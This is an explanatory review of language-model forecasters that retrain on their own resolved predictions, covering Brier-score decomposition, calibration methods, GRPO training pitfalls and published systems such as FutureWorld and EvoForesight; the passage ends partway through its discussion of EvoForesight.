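# Does a forecaster that retrains on its own resolved predictions get better or worse, and how to tell

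## What a self-retraining forecaster is, and what improvement means

An automated forecaster is a computer program that estimates how likely a future event is. For example, it might give a 65% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate in June. Most recent forecasters run on a large language model, which searches the web for evidence, reasons about it in writing and produces a probability. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, someone records the result, which is called the resolved outcome.

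A self-retraining forecaster changes itself using the resolved outcomes of its own forecasts. Research groups published several such systems in 2026, usually expecting accuracy to rise steadily as outcomes accumulate. Whether it does depends partly on how the system learns and partly on what counts as "more accurate".

### One question, from asking to update

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs once a day. Its software collects candidate questions from 72 websites, typically around 2,000 a day, and keeps 500 of them, spread across subjects. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F.

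At 20:00 the evening before, the forecaster receives the question and must run at least one web search before answering. Say it reads a few weather pages and gives a probability of 0.30. The software stores the forecast with its time and all the searches and reasoning behind it, because the forecast can't be scored yet. At 20:30 the next day, the software tries to fetch the recorded temperature. If the high was 84°F, the outcome is 1, and the score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. The training software then uses the negative of the score as a reward to adjust the model.

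The forecaster makes four separate attempts at each question, and training compares how well they score. Suppose the attempts are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. If the outcome is 1, the attempts at 0.30 and 0.40 score better than the average score of the four, so training makes the reasoning behind them more likely in future and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. If the outcome is 0, the same four attempts push the model the opposite way. One question therefore teaches the model very little, and Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that a single outcome can reward luck. The hope is that training on hundreds of questions a day will make up for this.

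Over five days of observation, about 36% of the software's questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues dropped them.

### The parts that can change

In the Dallas example, the loop changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Other ways of updating the forecaster take less computation.

One option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its output. If events that the model put at 90% have happened only 75% of the time, a small correction layer can change its 90% forecasts to 75%. Xu and colleagues cite a more elaborate corrector that also takes the text of the forecast as input, and it outperformed training the model itself for forecasting.

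A forecaster can also keep written lessons. *ForeDreamer* (2026) describes a system that stores short pieces of advice on what to search for, how to combine evidence and how to set the probability. After a forecast is scored, the system tries adding, rewriting or deleting one piece of advice, and keeps the edit only if it improves the system's score on a small pool of validation questions. The underlying language model does not change.

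A forecaster can also change the questions it trains on. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, built EvoForesight, which updates its weights and stored skills and also revises its own instructions for writing questions, so that new ones target the weaknesses it has shown. Strictly, self-retraining means changing the weights, the stored lessons or the probability corrections, but the choice of questions determines what the forecaster learns from. It can also distort the measurement. If the same adaptive questions are used for both training and scoring, a change in score could come from the questions as well as from the forecaster. Chen and colleagues evidently saw this problem, because they switched off adaptive question-writing for their evaluation.

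### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap from the Dallas example, averaged over questions, and lower is better. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, and only the first happens, the squared gaps are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, which average 0.31. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a program that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster did worse than that because of one confident miss, the 0.9.

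A little algebra explains why developers trust the score as a training signal. Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q equals p, so no strategy beats stating the true chance. Even a forecaster that knows the true chance exactly can't remove the first term.

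The same expression also describes a batch of past questions that all received the probability q and of which a share p came true. The term (q − p)² measures miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. The other term, p(1 − p), is small only when nearly all or nearly none of the batch came true. This requires discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A correction layer that swaps one number for another can repair calibration, but it cannot supply discrimination because it changes every 90% forecast to the same new number.

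A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, with a separate question about each. A forecaster that gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the eventual winner from the others. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Its calibration is worse, because one of its five 10% forecasts came true, a rate of 20%. But its forecasts are more useful, and its Brier score is better, at roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099.

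### Why the mix of questions matters

A forecaster that knows only the base rate b, the frequency with which events of a given type happen, states b every time. With p and q both equal to b, its expected score is b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. The first score is about five times the second, although the forecaster's skill is the same in both cases.

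Paleka and colleagues conclude that Brier scores are not comparable across base rates. Their example has 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that becomes perfect on the rare events but learns nothing about the coin flips gets an average score of about 0.125. One that learns nothing about the rare events but lowers its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, so it looks like the better forecaster.

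Their numbers also show that the average score can change over time even if the forecaster doesn't. With the 50–50 mix of coin flips and rare events, a forecaster that always states the base rate averages about 0.149. If the next month has 20 coin flips and 80 rare events, the same forecaster averages 0.088, which is about 40% lower.

### The case for expecting steady gains

The people who build these loops have a good argument for training on outcomes. Most training signals for language models come from human annotators, who are expensive, or from other models, whose biases carry over. A forecaster can instead learn from what actually happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) opens with the line "Time creates free supervision", and for many questions that is almost literally true. Checking a thermometer in Dallas costs almost nothing, and its reading does not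 depend on the forecast. A forecaster also cannot have memorised the answer to a live question, because the answer does not exist yet.

The supply of questions is also practically endless. Chen and colleagues collect news from 125 websites every day and generate questions that resolve the following day. Because forecasting the true probability gives the best Brier score on average, training to improve the score should move forecasts closer to the true probabilities.

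These gains could also compound. If one round leaves the forecaster a little better, the next round starts with better searches and reasoning to learn from. Chen and colleagues report that the gains in their system "compound rather than saturate", with stored skills improving forecasts round by round.

Most of this argument is hard to fault for a question about the weather, but the step to compounding is weak. A forecaster with a constant flow of correct answers always has something to learn from, but it may draw the wrong lessons, and what it learned in March may no longer hold in September. Chen and colleagues concede that stability is not guaranteed when the world drifts. Turtel and colleagues trained on events that had already resolved and did not evaluate feedback loops in deployment. The assumption that outcomes are independent of forecasts is also safer for temperatures than for share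 prices, where people may trade on the forecast.

### Why an average score moves

If the forecaster's average monthly Brier score falls, retraining may be the cause, but the score can also fall for reasons that don't involve learning from resolved forecasts.

The questions may have become easier because the base rates moved, as in the example above, or because it was a quiet month in which incumbents won and prices stayed in their usual range. World shift is a change in the events or the questions that alters scores even if the forecaster stays the same. It can raise or lower scores, and a turbulent month will make a stable forecaster look as though it is getting much worse.

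The outside inputs may have improved. A new base model, the general-purpose language model on which the forecaster runs, can change scores substantially. Lee and colleagues report results from ForecastBench, a benchmark of regularly refreshed forecasting questions, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo scored worse than 0.2 in summer 2024 while the newer GPT-4o scored 0.133. Replacing the older model with the newer one could have lowered a forecaster's score by more than 0.06 even if the forecaster had not learned from a single outcome. Handling search results better also helps. In the *ForeDreamer* experiments, the same model averaged 0.206 when it read the raw search results in full and 0.188 when a standard retrieval step selected among them first. Han and colleagues let their forecaster use prediction market and odds sites, so its scores could improve merely because more questions have a public price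 that it can look up.

Leaderboards do not separate these causes. Chen and colleagues rate forecasters by head-to-head results, and EvoForesight's forecasting module beat every rival design on each of four base models, by between 0.5 and 10.7 points. But its own rating varied by 9 points with the base model, from 53.1 on the weakest to 62.2 on the strongest. The lead over rivals is real, but it combines good design with whatever the system learned from outcomes, so isolating the learning requires comparing the system with itself.

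### Improvement and degradation

Measuring improvement requires a frozen copy, a saved earlier version of the forecaster that no longer learns. Both versions answer the same new questions at the same time, with the same search tools. The retrained version has improved if it scores better than the frozen copy and degraded if it scores worse. Only this kind of degradation counts as drift in the forecaster itself. The measure is the paired difference, which is the gap between the two scores on each question, averaged over all questions. A month of harder questions worsens both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference.

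If the forecaster moves to a new base model, the frozen copy has to move to it too. Otherwise, comparing the two can't separate the effect of the upgrade from the effect of retraining. Switching the frozen copy is easy enough when the forecaster's lessons are stored in a file, but awkward when they are stored in the model's weights.

Some published work comes close to this standard. In two studies, every version of the model answered the same questions, so an easier month can't explain the results. Han and colleagues saved their model after each of eight days of training and ran all nine versions, including the untrained one, on 500 questions on the same day. Turtel and colleagues compared their trained model with its untrained base on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the Brier score was 0.247 for the base and 0.179 for the trained model.

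A forecaster's average score can improve even when retraining has made its forecasts worse. In a hypothetical case where lower scores are better, a forecaster averages 0.21 in the spring. Its operator saves a copy and lets the original retrain on the spring's outcomes. The retrained forecaster averages 0.18 in the summer, but the frozen copy would have averaged 0.17 on the same questions.

| | Spring questions | Summer questions |
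|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Retrained version | 0.21 (before retraining) | 0.18 |

The chart shows an improvement of 0.03. Easier questions and better inputs improved the score by 0.04, and retraining worsened it by 0.01. The operator would have done better not to retrain the forecaster, but can't tell this from the chart. Retraining can also help while the average score gets worse. If the average had risen from 0.21 to 0.24 in a difficult summer while the frozen copy's average rose to 0.26, retraining would have helped by 0.02.

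Improvement in this sense is relative, so a forecaster can beat its frozen copy and still be bad. If the retrained forecaster has a Brier score of 0.27 and its frozen copy has 0.29, both do worse than a program that always answers 50%, which scores 0.25.

The definition lets an operator check the claim that gains compound. If they do, the newest version's lead over the original frozen copy should keep widening each round. A lead that appears after the first update and then stays the same is a one-off gain, however many outcomes the forecaster later collects.

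## What resolved outcomes can teach a forecaster

Whether a retrained forecaster can keep pulling ahead of its frozen copy depends on how much it learns from each outcome, and one outcome carries very little information. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. One forecaster states 60% and another states 70%. Their Brier scores depend on what happens:

| | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 70% | Difference |
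|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (60% chance) | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Event does not happen (40% chance) | 0.36 | 0.49 | +0.13 |

On average, the forecast of 70% costs only a little more:

0.6 × (−0.07) + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.01.

On any single question, though, the difference is either −0.07 or +0.13. These values lie 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation, which measures how far single results typically stray from their average, is

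0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.098.

The noise is about ten times as large as the signal, and the worse forecast gets the better score 60% of the time.

Averaging over many questions reduces the noise. If a forecaster's probabilities are always too high by d, this error adds an average of d² to its Brier score per question, with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)), where p is the true chance. Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation by √n, so it equals d² when n = 4p(1 − p)/d². With a true chance of 60%, this takes about 11 questions for an error of 30 percentage points, 96 for an error of 10 points and 384 for an error of 5 points. A reliable conclusion requires several times as many.

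Outcomes can therefore correct a large error quickly if it affects many questions. General overconfidence is one such error, because nearly every resolved question provides evidence about it. A forecaster that overrates incumbents in Portuguese elections might make an equally large error, but it will get only a handful of relevant outcomes in a decade.

### Correcting the probabilities

The lightest form of self-retraining learns just two numbers from all the resolved forecasts. Platt scaling, a method from 1999, replaces each forecast q with

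q′ = sigmoid(a · logit(q) + b).

Here logit(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds, and the sigmoid function turns log odds back into a probability. With a = 1 and b = 0, the probability stays the same.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the formula takes the square root of the odds. A forecast of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. The same correction turns 10% into 25% and leaves 50% unchanged, so it suits an overconfident forecaster. A value of a above 1 suits an underconfident one, and b moves every forecast in the same direction. With a = 1 and b = −0.405, for example, the odds shrink by a third and a forecast of 60% becomes 50%.

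Software chooses a and b by minimising the log loss on resolved questions. The log loss on a question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The 90% forecasts in the earlier example came true 75% of the time, so moving them to 75% improves the expected Brier score by (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225. But the correction never changes the order of the forecasts as long as a is positive.

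*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) updates a and b after every outcome so that the correction can adapt as conditions change. In one simulation, Gupta and Ramdas trained a simple model on 1,000 data points and then steadily shifted the inputs away from the training data. Eventually the model gave higher probabilities to events that were less likely, and the updated correction reversed its ranking. Recalibration normally can't improve discrimination, and it did so here only because the model's ranking was backwards.

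Gupta and Ramdas also bound how far the total log loss can exceed that of the best fixed pair (a, b) chosen in hindsight. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. For one version of the method, it is 22B ln(BT) over T questions, where B is the maximum allowed value of √(a² + b²) for the fixed pair. If B is 1, this is about 0.15 per question after 1,000 questions, which is large given that always answering 50% produces a log loss of 0.69 per question. After 10,000 questions it is about 0.02. The guarantee is therefore very weak for a forecaster with a few hundred outcomes, although they note that ordinary Platt scaling does well in practice with few samples.

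Doing as well as the best pair also doesn't guarantee calibration, because the best pair may fit badly. An adversary can defeat any rule that announces a definite probability by making the event happen whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and preventing it otherwise.

Foster and Vohra found a way around this in 1998, and Gupta and Ramdas build on their result. The forecaster chooses its forecast at random from probabilities that can be very close together. The adversary knows how likely each choice is but not which one the forecaster will make. The forecaster can then make its long-run calibration error arbitrarily small, whatever the adversary does.

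The method needs no knowledge of the events, so the result can't be a sign of skill. When Gupta and Ramdas ran such an algorithm on historical rain data without any weather information, its forecasts settled on the average frequency of rain. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes more generally that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore judge a forecaster by its Brier score, which they split into a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score is the p(1 − p) term from the earlier formula, averaged over groups of events that received the same forecast. It is low when the events within each group mostly have the same outcome, whatever probability the forecaster gave them. They then ask whether a correction can improve the calibration score without worsening the refinement score.

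A forecaster can use its resolved predictions to correct its miscalibration. Suppose it gives an event a probability in the 70s. The software looks up all earlier forecasts in the 70s, finds that 85% of those events happened, and announces 85%. The original number serves only to label the group. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates the guarantee that, leaving aside error terms, the new forecasts beat the old Brier score by at least the old calibration score. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20, of which 0.03 is miscalibration, would end up near 0.17. No fixed relabelling of its groups gets below that, so any further improvement has to come from sorting events better.

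Gupta and Ramdas tested this kind of grouping on top of their updated Platt scaling. They used four public datasets with artificial drift, including one in which they sorted a bank's customers by age and predicted who would open a deposit account. The combination had the lowest calibration error of the methods they tried, and the forecasts separated events almost as well as before. A forecaster of world events has far fewer outcomes. If it splits 200 outcomes evenly into ten groups, the standard error of each group's average can be as large as 11 percentage points, so it is safer to start by fitting two parameters to all 200.

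### Training the weights

To sort events better, a language model has to search and reason differently, which usually means changing its weights. Most published attempts use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for mathematics problems. The Dallas example followed its basic step. In symbols, each attempt i at a question earns the reward rᵢ = −(qᵢ − y)², where y is the outcome, and training makes its text more or less likely in proportion to its advantage,

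Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

Noise in the outcomes does not push the model in a wrong direction on average. Suppose the true chance is 80% and the model makes two attempts, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% attempt scores better, with an advantage of +0.015. If it does not happen, the 90% attempt has an advantage of −0.085. Its average advantage is 0.8 × 0.015 − 0.2 × 0.085 = −0.005, so over many such questions training moves the model away from 90% and towards 80%.

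Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts all questions on the same scale but harms training on uncertain events. With two attempts, the division turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The 90% attempt gets +1 in the 80% of cases where the event happens and −1 in the rest, for an average of +0.6. Training therefore moves the model towards 90%, and then towards 95% if its next attempts are 90% and 95%. The true probability is the best answer under the Brier score because confident misses, though rare, carry a heavy penalty, and the division shrinks that penalty to the size of an ordinary gain.

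*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. The model only had to learn one probability per category, between 1% and 99%. With standard GRPO, it learned to state 1% for every category with a true rate below half and 99% for every category above half. Without the division, it learned the true rates almost exactly. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

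They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of real gene experiments, and the gaps were 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. A developer could easily miss the problem by checking only how often the model's yes-or-no call matched the observed result, counting any forecast above 50% as a yes. That share was almost the same, at 67% with the division and 68% without. Bereket and Leskovec also found that the bias grows as the model becomes more overconfident, which is a concern for a forecaster that keeps retraining.

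Their experiments rewarded the logarithm of the probability rather than the Brier score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out what happens under other scoring rules, including the Brier score. For large groups of attempts, the division has the same effect as replacing the true chance with a distorted one. To find it, take the probability of each outcome, divide it by the spread of the rewards that the attempts would earn under that outcome, and rescale the results to add up to 1. For a model that splits its attempts evenly between 80% and 90%, the spreads are 0.015 and 0.085. The distorted chance is

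(0.8/0.015) ÷ (0.8/0.015 + 0.2/0.085) ≈ 0.96.

Training moves the model as though an event with an 80% chance had a 96% chance. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division, the division worsened the Brier score but did not significantly change accuracy. As in the earlier experiments, it mostly harmed calibration.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found the same overconfidence with real events in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, their model reasoned that this was very unlikely and gave a probability of exactly 0. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale. The share fell to 7.9% when they removed the division by the standard deviation. They also tried ReMax,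 a related method that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and omits this division.

Even without the division, some answers mixed Chinese with English or broke down into gibberish, so Turtel, Franklin and colleagues added penalties for nonsense and for missing explanations. They also showed the model the questions in date order, and each one only once, because repeated passes made it memorise the outcomes.

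Leaving out the division has since become common. *Future-as-Label* omits it, as do *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) and *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic. Mantic also found that training was steadier with the Brier reward than with the logarithmic one, possibly because the Brier reward limits the penalty for a single confident miss.

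### How much the noise costs

Even an unbiased method may need more outcomes than anyone has. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) compared learning from outcomes with learning from the underlying probabilities. He trained a small Qwen model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version rewarded closeness to the right answer. The second treated the right answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so an answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. The third rewarded only the answer's format, so the model learned nothing about the content.

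After 512 problems, the model trained on the right answers was correct about 75% of the time, the one trained only on format about 67.5%, and the one trained on random outcomes about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concludes that the noise in the outcomes was usually harmful. But the model trained on random outcomes scored only one standard deviation below the format-only model, so it seems safer to say that it learned nothing useful from 512 noisy outcomes. In a separate attempt on resolved questions from two forecasting sites, his models ended up answering 50% to every question.

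Levy kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and in an October 2026 note he says that this weakens his results on outcomes. The caveat is fair for the mathematics problems, where the division would push an answer of 60 towards 100. The division is a weaker explanation for the collapse to 50%, because it normally pushes forecasts towards the extremes.

His more successful models learned from prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the market's estimate of the probability is about 60%, so training on prices removes most of the coin-flip noise. After training on 512 markets, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Learning from prices is more efficient but more limited, because training a forecaster to match the market doesn't teach it where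 the market is wrong, and prices exist only for questions that people trade.

### Trials on past questions

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so most trials use questions that have already resolved. The events must have happened after the model's original training data ends, and the model sees only news from before the forecast date, although answers can still leak through. Two recent additions to this work are *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), in which the model searches for its own evidence during training, and Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for users of Tinker, the company's training service.

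| Trial | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | 1,265, later | Brier 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 500 generated, later | Brier 0.243 to 0.198 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | about 52,000 from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | 302, later | Better Brier score than the much larger GPT OSS 120B |
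| Thinking Machines with Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 | Metaculus tournament, inside the training period | Baseline score 38.6 to 45.8 |
| Thinking Machines, Tinker recipe | Qwen3.8-27B | 1,024 | 256, later | Brier 0.200 to 0.171 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events | 230 events, later | Multi-option Brier 0.731 to 0.626 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | 265, later | Calibration error 0.185 to 0.128 |

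The scores aren't comparable across rows because they use different scales. Mantic's baseline score gives 0 to a forecaster that always answers 50% and 100 to one with perfect foresight. The multi-option Brier score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so it can reach 2. But every trial compares a trained model with its untrained version or with other models on the same questions, and together the trials are good evidence that training on outcomes can improve a language model's forecasts.

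The 2025 trial by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues has the cleanest separation in time between training and testing, because every test forecast came after the last training outcome. Training on the 10,000 Polymarket questions improved the score from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts per question improved it to 0.190. The market's prices scored 0.151, still much better than the trained model.

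Other splits separate training and test data less strictly. In *Future-as-Label*, the training forecasts run until 30 January 2025 and the test forecasts begin on 1 February. Some training questions took weeks to resolve, so a live forecaster could not have learned from all of them before the test began. Mantic's training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but it had trained on later events that may depend on what happened that spring, so the trial is weaker evidence about how well the model forecasts events that come after its training data.

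### Better numbers or better sorting

Some of these gains could have come from a correction layer. On the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, the untrained model's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.2175 across ten groups of forecasts. Shifting the forecasts in a group by that group's gap improves their Brier score by the gap squared. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so a correction fitted with hindsight would have improved the score by at least 0.2175² ≈ 0.047. Training improved it by 0.068. A correction fitted in advance would do somewhat worse than one fitted with hindsight, but it would take far less compute than training a 32-billion-parameter model. *Future-as-Label* compares the trained model with repeated sampling and with a larger model, but not with a recalibrated version of the untrained one.

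Ye and colleagues have better evidence that training can improve the sorting. Their model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time after training, up from 41.6%, and a correction that preserves the order of the options could not have changed the top choice. To separate search from forecasting, they gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to the same readers, including two models from other companies. Every reader's Brier score was better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Training improved both skills, but most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities.

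Afifi and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. Their trained model made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8, which they describe as learning discipline about evidence. Its calibration clearly improved, but its Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. They had selected uncertain questions and hidden the market price, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 under the same conditions. The trained model's lead of 0.002 on 265 questions is far too small to show that it is the better forecaster.

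Fewer searches can also be a bad sign. Ye and colleagues applied Chandak and colleagues' training method to GLM-4.5-Air, using articles fetched in advance, and then let the model search for itself. The trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, while the untrained model made 12.4. Its Brier score got worse on one benchmark, from 0.731 to 0.765, and better on another, from 0.612 to 0.583. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, but a model trained on a fixed set of articles may not have learned when to look for more.

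### The questions matter too

How much a forecaster can learn from an outcome depends on the quality of the question. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write open-ended questions from about 248,000 news articles. For a question such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, the forecaster had to give a name and a probability. Sixty percent of the candidate questions failed basic checks, usually because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Even among the selected questions, over 40% contained the answer in their text.

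Qwen3-8B became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions. The researchers suspect that it learned to look for giveaways in the question, which doesn't help when the event hasn't happened yet. Once they removed the leaked answers, training improved its forecasts. Training on the 10,000 questions left after all the filtering steps produced better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. An automated loop that writes its own questions could easily produce ones that leak their answers, and training on more of them would make its forecasts worse.

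With the Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess made with low confidence received very little reward. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced that share to about 4%.

Ye and colleagues trained a model on several forecasts of each event, made on different dates before it resolved and using only the news available on each date. This gave them 3,965 training forecasts from 1,028 events. Training on one date per event improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.668, and training on several dates improved it to 0.626. The extra benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The repeated forecasts train the model on different amounts of evidence, but they do not add independent outcomes, because all forecasts of an event share one result. A notebook that carried the model's earlier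 reasoning from date to date did not help further.

### More training is not always better

The Tinker recipe is unusually informative because it publishes the score every 16 training steps. The 256 validation questions were the same each time. These are the Brier scores for the two models, converted from the recipe's rewards:

| Training step | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
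| 16 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| 32 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| 48 | 0.178 | 0.194 |
| 64 | 0.174 | 0.159 |
| 80 | 0.180 | 0.163 |
| 96 | 0.193 | 0.169 |
| 112 | 0.171 | 0.161 |
| 128 | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The improvement was less consistent than the recipe describes. The Qwen model lost about 70% of what it had gained between steps 64 and 96, and GLM-5.3 lost about two-thirds of its early gain between steps 16 and 48. Both recovered and finished with their best scores, but an operator who stopped training near either low point would have deployed a much weaker forecaster.

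Step 64 is also the end of the first pass through the training questions. The second pass improved the Qwen model by only 0.003 and GLM-5.3 by about 0.006, a small gain for twice the training. That is still better than the severe overfitting that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues reported from repeated passes. Mantic's model stopped improving after its seven-point gain, although training continued.

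Early gains followed by a plateau are roughly what we should expect when a forecaster learns from single outcomes, because large errors that run through many questions disappear first, and each smaller error takes many more outcomes to detect. Chandak and colleagues found some evidence against a plateau. When they trained an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, on larger and larger subsets of their questions, its scores kept improving up to the full set. But that model started out much weaker, so it had more large errors to remove.

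All these trials trained a model in a single run on a fixed set of historical questions and then tested it. None repeated the process on newly resolved forecasts, as FutureWorld and EvoForesight do in their different ways. The historical trials show that a model can learn from outcomes, but they can't show that the tenth round of retraining helps as much as the first, or at all. Chandak and colleagues also found no notable difference between training on questions in date order and training on them in random order. This suggests that the model mostly learned general forecasting habits, which it needs to learn only once, so later rounds may help less.

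## Systems that update on their own live forecasts

A few research groups have built systems that forecast future events, update when the results come in, and forecast again, rather than only training once on old questions. Their track records are still short, and only some include a comparison with a version that did not update.

### Eight days of weight updates

FutureWorld is the most direct test of updating a model's weights on live outcomes. Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 new questions a day for eight days, using the daily loop from the Dallas example. Each update applied only to text the model had written, including its search queries, and not to the web pages it retrieved. An attempt without a valid probability got a reward of −1, the same as a completely wrong forecast.

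If the usual share of questions never resolved, about 320 a day did, or roughly 2,600 over the whole run. That is more than some of the historical trials used and far fewer than others.

Han and colleagues tested all nine versions of each model on the same 500 questions. Yes-or-no accuracy generally rose with each day of training, and the Brier score and calibration error fell. They plot the scores with 95% confidence intervals but describe only the direction of change in the text. The final version also beat the untrained one in most subject areas, so the gain did not come from one easy topic.

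The trained models were compared with a frozen copy of the untrained model, so easier questions and better search tools can't explain the gain, but it is less clear what the models learned. Many of the questions come from templates, such as whether the high in Dallas will fall in a particular two-degree band. The answer for most bands is no, so a model that starts out giving each one 30% can improve a lot by learning to lower its forecasts to 10%. This would be a real improvement, but a correction layer could probably have produced much of it. Han and colleagues did not test a recalibrated version of the untrained model. They also had no format-only control like the one in Levy's thesis, which was rewarded only for giving a valid probability, so some of the early gain may come from better formatting.

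All the test questions also came from one day, and scores can vary widely between days. In the separate daily benchmark that Han and colleagues run, GPT-5.4 with web search scored 47.4 out of 100 on 3 May 2026 and 21.7 two days later, with no retraining in between. Comparing versions on the same day removes most of this variation, but the size of the gain could still depend on the day. If few surprising things happened on the test day, a model that had learned to expect no change would look better than it is. Confidence intervals based on the 500 questions can't account for this, or for variation between training runs.

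The daily benchmark partly fills the gap. Han and colleagues ran the trained and untrained models on it for five consecutive days, with up to 50 questions a day in four formats, including numeric and multiple-choice questions with up to 26 options for the latter. All three models did better after training, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions, and some beat GPT-5.4. But the benchmark is small. Yes-or-no questions make up a quarter of the score, and there are at most five a day, so getting one more of them right can raise a model's score for the day by 5 points. The improvement over the untrained models is more convincing than the wins over GPT-5.4.

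Every training question resolved the next day, which gives the loop fast feedback but favours questions where yesterday's value is a good guide to tomorrow's. A model might get better at forecasting next-day temperatures and hog prices without improving on an election six months away. Eight days is also too short for conditions to change much. The test shows that the eighth version was better than the untrained one at the end of the run. It is unknown whether it would still be better a month later, or whether the model would still be improving on an eightieth day of training.

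### Weights, skills and harder questions in EvoForesight

EvoForesight updates more parts of the forecaster and reports results for each separately. Chen and colleagues split the work between a search team, which collects evidence while a question is still open, and a prediction team, which reads the saved evidence and gives a probability. They train only the prediction team, so they can train on the same question many times after it resolves without the model looking up the answer. However, this means weight training can't improve the searches.

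Of the two methods tested for changing the weights, the simpler one fine-tunes the model on its own successful forecasts. It was applied to a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, for two rounds. The first round used 600 training examples and improved the multi-option Brier score from 0.651 to 0.636. The second used 1,000 examples but improved the score only to 0.630, less than half the first round's gain.

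The other way is reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 points for both models tested. On a test of 300 questions, that would be about four more correct answers. Numeric forecasts improved more clearly, by 0.31 and 0.38 on a score that penalises ranges for being too wide or missing the answer.

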